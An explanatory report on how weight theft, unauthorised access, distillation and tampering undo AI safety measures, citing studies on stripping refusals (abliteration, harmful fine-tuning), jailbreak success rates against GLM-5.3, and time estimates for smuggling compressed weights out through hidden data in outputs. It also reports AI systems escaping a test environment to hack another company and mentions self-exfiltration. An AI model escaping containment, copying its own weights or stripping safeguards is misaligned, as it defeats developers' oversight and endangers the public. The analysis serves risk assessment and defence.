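# How Cybersecurity Failures Can Cause or Worsen Systemic Risks from Advanced AI Models

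## How a security failure can undo safety measures

For an advanced AI model, cybersecurity means preventing unauthorised people and programs from copying, using or changing the model. Safety means limiting the harm that the model does or helps its users do. Safety depends on cybersecurity because most safety measures work only while the developer controls the model. If the developer loses that control, a danger that those measures had reduced can return through someone else's use of the model, or in another form.

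### Parameters, training and serving

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. A number called a parameter, or weight, sets the strength of each connection between them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, developers begin with pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network processes a very large collection of text and other data, and the training program adjusts the parameters whenever the network makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model by using people or automatic checks to reward good answers and penalise bad ones, which changes the parameters again. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

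Training an advanced AI model takes a lot of money and computing power, and produces a set of files. Anyone who copies those files has the trained model without paying for the training, and needs only enough computing power to run it.

To serve a model, the developer loads its parameters onto chips in a data centre and uses them to process each request. Users reach the model through an app or by sending requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API). Other software stands between the user and the parameters. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The developer of a closed model can update it, restrict it, withdraw it and see who is using it for what, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. The developer of an open-weight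 model lets anyone download its parameters, and gives up most of these powers on release.

### What counts as a systemic risk

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for the most capable AI models. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Such a model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

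A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the developer, the companies that build on the model and the people who use their products.

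The standard for "most advanced" changes every few months. The Act adds a fixed threshold by presuming that a model belongs to the class if its training took more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety guidance for such models doubted that this threshold would remain suitable. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, and that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. If the changing standard is the one that counts, a stolen model matters most while it is new.

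(The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risk" for something else, the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs. The Act's meaning is the relevant one for theft and tampering.)

The guidance itself is the *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories. Its safety and security chapter names four systemic risks that every provider covered by the chapter has to assess:

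- weapons: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence: help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them automatically;
- harmful manipulation: distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

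The descriptions of the weapons and cyber offence risks include lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Those two risks therefore depend heavily on who has access to the model, and a thief who passes on a copy lowers those barriers. Loss of control depends less on outsiders, because it can begin inside the developer's own systems without a break-in.

### Where the protections sit

Safety mitigations limit what a model does or for whom, while security mitigations keep unauthorised people or programs from reaching, copying or changing it. As *Recital 114* sets out, the AI Act requires both from providers of models with systemic risk, and the *Code of Practice* has a separate commitment for each. The Code also lists weak infrastructure security and a model's vulnerability to theft or leakage among the possible sources of systemic risk, which makes poor security part of the risk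 a provider has to assess.

Whether a safety mitigation survives a security failure depends mostly on where it is implemented. Some mitigations are built into the model's parameters. The main one is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model during post-training for declining harmful requests. The tendency to decline is then stored in the same parameters as the model's abilities. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data also works through the parameters, because the model never learns that material well.

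Other mitigations are part of the serving system, outside the model's parameters. Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out, monitoring software looks for patterns of misuse, and account checks establish who the customer is. A third group depends on the organisation's staff, who can investigate an incident, close an account, repair a fault or withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people using or sharing the copies they already have.

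One safety mitigation listed in the *Code of Practice*, keeping the parameters off public download sites at least at first, does not fit neatly into any of these places. It consists entirely of the developer keeping the parameters to itself, so theft ends it immediately, whatever happens to the other mitigations.

Security failures add to a risk that exists even when a model is protected. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

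### Four routes of failure

*Recital 115*, on the European Commission's site, says providers should consider accidental leakage, unauthorised release, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. To determine which protections remain after a failure, it is more useful to sort failures by what the other party obtains: the model's parameters, use of the model, an imitation of it, or the ability to change it.

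Copying a model's parameters gives an attacker the most freedom to remove its safety measures. An employee, an intruder or malicious software can move the files out, and the *Code of Practice* also covers the possibility that a model moves its own. The new holder can then run the model on other machines. According to Casper and colleagues, outsiders who hold a model's parameters can trivially switch off external filters and can undo the refusal training with further training. Nobody can monitor the copies centrally or recall them. Casper and colleagues were writing about openly published models, but the same applies to stolen ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that theft could be worse than open publication, since closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation or legal position to protect.

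An intruder with unauthorised access uses the model where it is hosted, for example through someone else's login or by breaking into the developer's internal systems. The intruder does not take the parameters, so the developer can cut off the access. Until then, how much protection remains depends on how the intruder got in. Developers need versions of a model with few or no safety mitigations to test its full abilities, and the *Code of Practice* expects evaluators to have access to them. An intruder who reaches such a version can use those abilities without first having to disable safety mitigations.

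In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation needs a teacher, so it cannot by itself push abilities past those of the best existing model. It can spread those abilities, even from a closed model, because it uses the teacher's outputs rather than its parameters. The student has its own parameters, so it learns the teacher's refusals only if the training examples contain them. Someone who wants a student that doesn't refuse can leave those examples out.

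If someone alters a model's parameters, its training data or the instructions that accompany it, the developer still has the model but can no longer be sure that the version in use is the one that passed the tests. The changes may include a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Filters and account checks may keep running as designed even though the model no longer matches its safety assessment.

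The loss of protections after copying is well documented for open-weight models. The entries below for the other routes are inferred from where each protection runs.

| Protection | Copied parameters | Unauthorised access | Imitation | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous data left out of training | Survives until the holder adds such data | Survives | Survives in part: the teacher has less to pass on | Survives unless someone adds such data |
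| Refusal training | Present at first; the holder can remove it | Survives, except in versions that lack it | Survives only if the student learns from refusals | Doubtful |
| Filters | Lost | Survive on the normal path to the model | Lost in the student | Survive unless the change affects them |
| Monitoring and account checks | Lost | Account checks have failed; monitoring may expose the intruder | May expose the questioning; lost in the student | Survive, but may miss a changed model |
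| Withdrawal and repair | Lost | Survive | Lost for the student | Survive once someone notices |

### Starting a harm and making it worse

A breach triggers a risk when it starts the harm itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. The failure to contain the systems led directly to the attack, without anyone having to steal the model and find a use for it. A backdoor could similarly trigger a risk if the altered model did damage where its owner had deployed it.

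Most thefts of model parameters would cause harm more slowly. At first, the theft may hurt only the developer. But more people can then use the model, with fewer safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The theft amplifies the existing risk from weapons or cyberattacks by making harm more likely or more severe.

The *Code of Practice* lists features that make a systemic risk more serious, and several of them apply to a stolen model. The harm may be hard or impossible to reverse, and a small number of actors may be enough to cause it. For example, a single thief could make the model available to everyone by posting its files online. The list also includes chain reactions. An attacker could use a stolen model to break into more companies, so a security failure can both trigger a risk and amplify it.

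When the breach is itself the attack, the developer can only try to stop it. After a quiet theft, the developer may have time to warn governments and likely victims, provided it has noticed the theft.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives a rough formula for a model that someone might steal:

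expected harm = harm left after mitigations + (chance of theft × unmitigated harm)

The developer normally keeps serving the model after a theft, so the thief's use adds to the continuing ordinary misuse.

Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that the harm left after mitigations is 1, the harm from the model without mitigations is 100, and the chance of theft over the model's life is 5%. Expected harm is then 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6, and five-sixths of it comes from the possibility of theft.

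Suppose the developer makes its safety mitigations ten times better. The first term falls from 1 to 0.1, and the total falls to 5.1. Halving the chance of theft instead brings the total to 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. Even perfect mitigations would leave a total of 5, because on these assumptions they have no effect on a stolen copy. With the other numbers unchanged, halving the chance of theft beats the tenfold improvement only if that chance starts above 1.8%.

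The weakest number is the chance of theft. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's parameters, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so there is no record from which to work out a rate. (An undetected theft would not appear in such a record anyway.)

The figure of 100 is also the same for every thief, although a state that keeps the model for its own research, a criminal group that rents it out and an activist who publishes it would cause very different amounts and kinds of harm. The figure depends, too, on the thief being able to run the model. A thief without enough suitable chips can do little with it, at least until they find computing power or a buyer who has it.

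If a freely available model can already do most of the damage that a stolen one could, only the extra harm should count towards the risk from theft. If that extra harm is 10 rather than 100, the total falls to 1.5. (The harm left after mitigations should also shrink, since some misusers would switch to the free model, but this example keeps it at 1.) Making mitigations ten times better now reduces the total to 0.6, while halving the chance of theft reduces it only to 1.25, so better mitigations have become the more effective option. The *Code of Practice* applies a crude version of this reasoning when it exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is free to download. In late 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, which suggests that much of the extra harm from a theft would occur in the first months, though a year is still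 a long time for a thief to have a capability that nobody has built defences against.

The formula also treats its terms as independent, though they are not fully so. Leaving dangerous data out of training lowers both the harm left after mitigations and the harm from a stolen copy, because the copy lacks the same knowledge. But some safety work can make theft more likely. Evaluators need deep access to a model to find its faults, and each additional person or machine with that access is another route through which the parameters could leak.

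## Leaked and published weights: which safeguards survive copying

In 2023 and 2024, somebody posted the parameters of two language models online without the developers' permission. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in. The leaks show that a developer can do little once strangers have the files. Open-weight models, which anyone may copy legally, provide evidence of what those strangers can do with them.

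### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access. Applicants had to belong to institutions, government agencies or non-governmental organisations and accept a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, and LLaMA beat OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks used to compare them.

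A week later, a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a torrent of the whole package. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to switch off. LLaMA had only been pre-trained, so it had no trained refusals to remove. Its main safeguard was vetting applicants, and the torrent let anyone get the model without being vetted.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", as Boughedda reported for Investing.com. The company filed takedown requests after copies appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A takedown request can remove a page from a site that complies, but it doesn't affect torrents or copies people have already downloaded. The model had spread across AI communities within days, according to The Verge's *Meta's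 powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023).

Within two weeks of the leak, Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford University had turned the smallest model into an assistant called Alpaca by training it on another model's answers, for less than $600. Approved researchers and people who used the torrent had identical files, so it is usually impossible to tell which projects needed the leak. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2, and after that a wrongdoer had little reason to use the leaked model.

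Press accounts from that month contain predictions of harm from the leak but no actual cases. The Verge, for example, quoted the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who expected "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The lack of reported cases is weak evidence about whether the leak caused harm, because a phishing email does not show which model wrote it.

In the second leak, which began with a customer, a model labelled "Miqu" appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan in late January 2024. Testers noticed that it was unusually good. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French company Mistral, in most early tests. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better.

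Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said in a post that VentureBeat quoted that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a company with early access had leaked Miqu. It was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 for its first customers. Mistral had quantised the leaked version, rounding its parameters to make the files smaller, and it carried a watermark. A watermark may help a developer identify whose copy leaked, but it cannot undo the leak. Mensch did not demand the model's removal, and suggested in a comment on its Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider attribution. Hobbyists later retrained Miqu and merged it with other models.

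### Why published models are useful evidence

Two leaks of fairly harmless models provide little evidence about the theft of a leading one today. Open-weight models provide many more cases. Someone who downloads one is in nearly the same technical position as a thief, and its developer has given up the same powers that a theft would take away, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes as "lost permanently". Researchers can therefore lawfully study what happens to a model after its developer loses control of it, as often as they like.

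### How cheaply refusals come off

Researchers had shown by late 2023 that refusal training was easy to undo. In *Shadow Alignment* (2023), Yang and colleagues further trained chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples, which took about one hour on one graphics chip (GPU). The models then complied with harmful requests and still answered ordinary ones well.

A year later, Arditi and colleagues offered an explanation in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each of the 13 open chat models they examined, refusal depended mostly on one pattern of internal activity. When they suppressed the pattern, the model stopped refusing and otherwise worked much as before. People now use the term "abliteration" for making this change permanent by editing the parameters so that the pattern no longer arises.

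When OpenAI prepared to publish gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that this problem would arise. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, considered an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not have built such a model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss-120b further as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's best training methods.

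The researchers first used reinforcement learning. The model tried out answers, and a program rewarded those that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

They then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. For biology they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. One test asks long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered one passed the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level, did better on all but one of the internal biology tests. (In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices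 meaningful help in creating a known threat.)

The cyber training used 264 hacking puzzles, and the model improved only slightly on a harder set that it had not seen. In simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, mistakes with tools or giving up on a promising approach too early, and had little to do with hacking itself.

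OpenAI released the model after its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this treatment had not brought it to the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The case for release therefore rested on the model's limited abilities, because its refusals had already failed. That argument does not apply to a stolen model that its developer kept closed because it was too capable.

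OpenAI was assessing its own product, though the paper acknowledges weaknesses in the assessment. The team did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so it probably underestimated them. The team also warned against judging each release only by how much it adds to what is already available, because a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous level.

A year later, in August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) launched GLM-5.3, an open model that did have worrying abilities. Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

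*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures behind that range. Anthropic tried each technique 50 times in a simulated world. Telling the model it was in a security exercise worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it, as though it had already decided to help, worked 92% of the time, and abliteration worked every time. Someone using Claude through Anthropic's API can try only the first technique, and Claude refused.

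The abliteration took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. Afterwards the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a practised team would need about $1,200 to do the same. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the model's release.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so it has a commercial interest in this result. But researchers without that interest have found much the same. In August 2026 the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) announced that its engineers and the non-profit group FAR.AI had tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. (A weak model without safeguards is still a weak model, so this does not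 mean that all 21 are dangerous.)

The earlier calculation with invented numbers assumed that mitigations have no effect on a stolen copy. That assumption now looks nearly true for refusal training, because a cost of a few thousand dollars would not deter anyone who had managed to steal a leading model and could afford to run it.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to put back

Refusal is a single behavior that covers many subjects, and a model that refuses a question still contains the answer, so an attacker can remove the behavior without knowing any biology. To restore missing knowledge, an attacker has to find the right texts, tell the sound ones from the faulty ones, and train the model until it has absorbed many separate facts. Wallace and colleagues noted that building some of their own biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

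Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text on dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subjects that stood in for biological threats, and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), more than ten times as long as defences that other researchers had added after pre-training had lasted.

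Those other defences are very weak. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put their limit at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps.

Ten thousand steps also take little computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, so the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations, which one modern AI chip can do in around nine hours. If the same amount of text were enough for a model a hundred times larger, the attack would take some 900 chip-hours, or about $1,800 at the $2 an hour implied by Anthropic's figures. So the computing might cost no more than stripping the refusals from GLM-5.3. The obstacle is collecting 300 million tokens of good material on a subject where much of the best material is hard to find, though a state with a weapons programme may already have it.

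A simpler way around the filter is to let the model look things up. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. The gpt-oss study is consistent with this, since browsing and the loss of refusals accounted for most of the gains in biology.

OpenAI's evidence on filtering is less encouraging. The company had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets by about half. It had not made that cut for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. When Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models, they did about equally well in biology. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance* if a model can still learn a subject from half the text on it, but not when nearly all of the text is removed. Nobody has published a test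 as thorough as *Deep Ignorance* on a model close to the size of today's leading ones, so it is uncertain how well filtering would work for them.

Filtering training data probably does little to prevent cyberattacks. Finding and exploiting software flaws mostly requires the same skills as writing and repairing software, and gpt-oss failed at hacking largely because it was a poor agent in general. If a developer removed enough code from the training data to prevent hacking, few people would want to buy the model.

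Developers also have to filter training data before they train the model. A developer that discovers a theft can tighten the filters and account checks around its own copy the same day, but it cannot change the information stored in the stolen copy.

### Where the comparison with theft breaks down

A stolen model could be more dangerous than any open one, most obviously because it could be more capable. The eight highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in October 2026 were all closed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article. Open models trailed by a few months.

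The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured that gap for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Vonk reports that CAISI also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models. On ExploitGym, which tests how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best US model scored 44.4%.

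Anthropic's tests put GLM-5.3 much closer to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and withheld from general release. In 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.3 succeeded fully 50 times and Mythos 56 times. CAISI counts the best of three attempts and gives partial credit, which explains some of the difference between its results and Anthropic's. It also compared GLM-5.3 with the best US models available in September, while Mythos dated from April.

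The lead that closed models have over open ones can shrink abruptly. In July 2026 the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3, another open model, on 41 tasks of this kind. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. GLM-5.3 came out the next month. If a thief's advantage is this lead, it may last months or weeks, and nobody can predict which.

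A thief might also steal a test version that has no refusals to remove. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss in biology with a "helpful-only" o3, and both CAISI and Anthropic tested US models with their safeguards switched off. A closed model may also contain more dangerous knowledge. OpenAI cut the biology data for the model it meant to publish but left it in for o4-mini, which it planned to offer only through an API.

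In other respects, a theft could do less damage than publication. Leading models need expensive hardware. GLM-5.3, for example, comes in 141 files and will not run on a laptop. Anyone can rent suitable machines, but users of an open model usually also get instructions from its publisher, and volunteers adapt it to cheaper equipment, as Gerganov did with LLaMA. A thief may get the parameters without the software that runs them efficiently, and would find it hard to ask for help in public.

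Secrecy matters even more. The person who posted LLaMA wanted everyone to have it, whereas an intelligence service that stole a model would probably want nobody else to know. Far fewer people could then misuse the copy, but defenders could not study it as they can an open model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3. Z.ai also held the parameters back for two weeks after the launch, whereas a thief would give defenders no notice.

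Published models are therefore good evidence of what happens to safeguards once weights are copied, but much weaker evidence of who would use a stolen model and for what.

### What misuse has come to light

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models (models modified to remove refusals) in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR's Huo Jingnan. A free tool can now remove a model's refusals automatically in a few minutes. These numbers measure supply, not demand, and some of the demand is legitimate. Security researchers use such models to study attacks, and police forces may use them to simulate terrorist plots.

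NPR described the evidence of misuse as anecdotal. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for the automated tool. Neither story shows that a model gave useful help or that anyone acted on it.

The firmest evidence of actual harm concerns sexual abuse images of children. Casper said in the November 2025 talk that people who make these images favour open models because the models run offline on the user's own device with little moderation. The harm is grave, but it differs from the weapons and large cyberattacks that the *Code of Practice* addresses, and it does not depend on the most advanced models.

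There is little evidence on cyberattacks. In January 2026, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters) reported that researchers had found thousands of internet servers running open models outside the big platforms' controls, hundreds of them with the guardrails removed. The researchers warned that criminals could misuse these servers. In August, the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. This is closer to the Code's cyber risk, but Axios does not mention anyone removing safeguards. An "open-source agent" can also be freely available software that sends requests to a closed model.

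Misuse of closed models is much better documented than misuse of downloaded or stolen ones because developers can see what their customers do, not because of how common it is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks and biology. Nobody can write an equivalent report on a downloaded or stolen model. Even CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, an October 2026 guide to the risks of open models, opens with a case of dangerous biological use of Claude, a closed model.

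Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued in early autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence of much change.

By the end of October, many serious software vulnerabilities had come to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. It is hard to draw conclusions from these vulnerabilities because defenders were searching for flaws as well as attackers, and a disclosure may not reveal which model found the flaw. Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack. Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from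 the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

A more serious problem with the comparison to April is that GLM-5.3 arrived after months of repairs to critical software. Between the announcement of Mythos and the release of GLM-5.3, Anthropic gave Mythos to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that software, as Fasano and colleagues report. Someone who had stolen Mythos in April could have searched the same software before it was repaired.

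## Copying a model's parameters out of a data centre

The LLaMA and Miqu files leaked through people who already had copies. An outsider who wants a leading closed model has to copy its parameters from the developer's machines. Doing this over a network means sending out a very large file unnoticed. There is no confirmed case of this, so the evidence consists of calculations and laboratory tests.

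### Why size helps the defender

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model roughly the size of GPT-4, assuming 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes (TB). A customer who gets ten pages of text a day from the model receives about 30 kilobytes, so it would take 120 million days of such use to equal the model's size. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, points out in its February 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that the emails and source code hackers usually steal are tiny compared with a model's parameters.

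The developer can't simply block outgoing data, because that data includes the answers customers pay for. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, write that the normal flow in and out of a provider's data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. With the 100 million daily text users that Brown and colleagues assumed, legitimate answers would add up to the size of the whole model in about 29 hours. The defender therefore has to limit outgoing data enough to prevent theft of the model while still letting customers' answers through.

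### How long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues imagined a thief who has already taken over an inference server (a machine that runs the model to answer requests) and can read the parameters, but who is not in the building. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the data in ordinary-looking answers and collect it through customer accounts. The number of days this takes is

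T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where

- M is the size of the model in bits before compression;
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression;
- E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day;
- N is the number of accounts the thief controls;
- s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

If the defender has the same chance p of catching the thief on each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

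(The paper calls c the "multiplicative reduction" in size, which might tempt a reader to enter 32 for 32-fold compression. Compressing the model would then make the theft slower. The paper's own estimate for c is 1/32, so it has to mean the fraction left.)

The other estimates are order-of-magnitude guesses. Brown and colleagues assumed that the thief could use at most 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of users, reasoning that more would be easy to spot. They also assumed that at most a tenth of the output could carry hidden data and that the daily chance of detection was 0.1%. Using the values most favourable to the thief, the formula gives the following times.

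| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

On the text-only service, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.25% to 83%. In every other row of the table, the chance is at least 89% even without compression. Sending each user one image per day speeds up the theft 51-fold, so offering images can matter more than compression. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on servers that send out only text and using separate machines to produce images and speech.

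The weakest part of Brown and colleagues' model is p, the daily chance of detection. They acknowledge that p stays the same however much traffic the thief generates, so in the formula a faster theft is always more likely to succeed, whereas a real thief who doubled the traffic would presumably run a greater risk. The results also depend heavily on the value of p. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, the text-only thief with a compressed model would succeed 15% of the time, not 83%.

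### How far a model can shrink

Developers already compress models, commonly to a half or a quarter of their original size, to make them cheaper to run. They need the compressed model to work well straight away, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much more compression this allows. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, to measure the remaining performance of two small open models after compression.

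| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction in size | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The paper's headline result is the 1.15-bit version of the smaller model, which lost only 1.6 points on the exam. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold. The exam score also doesn't capture all the damage. When predicting ordinary web text, the compressed model was about 1.5 times as uncertain about each next token as the original.

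The repair took a billion tokens of training, around 0.01% of what Qwen2 had originally needed. A network with random parameters scored 25.6 after the same training, so the ability must have come from the compressed parameters, not the repair.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. The researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many, so the drop may be due more to the limited repair than to the model's size. At 3 bits per parameter, their method did no better on this model than an existing one designed for everyday use.

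Brown and colleagues nevertheless suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. That figure is based on reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original parameters and the rebuilt ones. The team lacked the resources to fully test what the compressed Llama could do. At 160-fold, a model with 70 billion parameters would take up about 0.9 gigabytes, less than a third of the space that Qwen2-1.5B needs uncompressed. A model compressed that far might still work well, but a small reconstruction error doesn't establish that it would. Even the 32-fold compression in the time estimates is slightly more than the team tested for its effect on ability, and at 28-fold the small model had already lost 8 points.

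A thief can probably shrink a model more than developers do for everyday use, perhaps about tenfold with some loss of quality. Nobody has shown how well this works on a leading model.

### Limiting what leaves

Redwood Research proposed capping the total amount of data that a data centre can upload. With a cap of 10 GB a month, even an attacker who controlled every server inside could take no more than 10 GB a month over the network. A developer can enforce the cap at the few cables that carry data out of the data centre, which is much simpler than securing every program on thousands of machines.

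Whether a limit on outgoing data can prevent this theft depends on how much text a model produces over its lifetime compared with its own size. In the post's example, a future model of 100 TB produces a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens in all. If the developer could compress each token to a tenth of a bit, the full output would total 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size. With outgoing data capped at that amount, even a thief who controlled every bit of it could not get the whole model out uncompressed.

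To squeeze text that far, the developer would place a weaker model, one it can afford to lose, outside the protected area. The weaker model predicts most of what the stronger one will write, and only the corrections have to cross the cable. In a small experiment reported with the post, this took less than one bit per token, but a tenth of a bit looked unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token the books would come to 100 TB, exactly the size of the model, and the guarantee would be gone. (A thief would still struggle to take over all of the traffic.)

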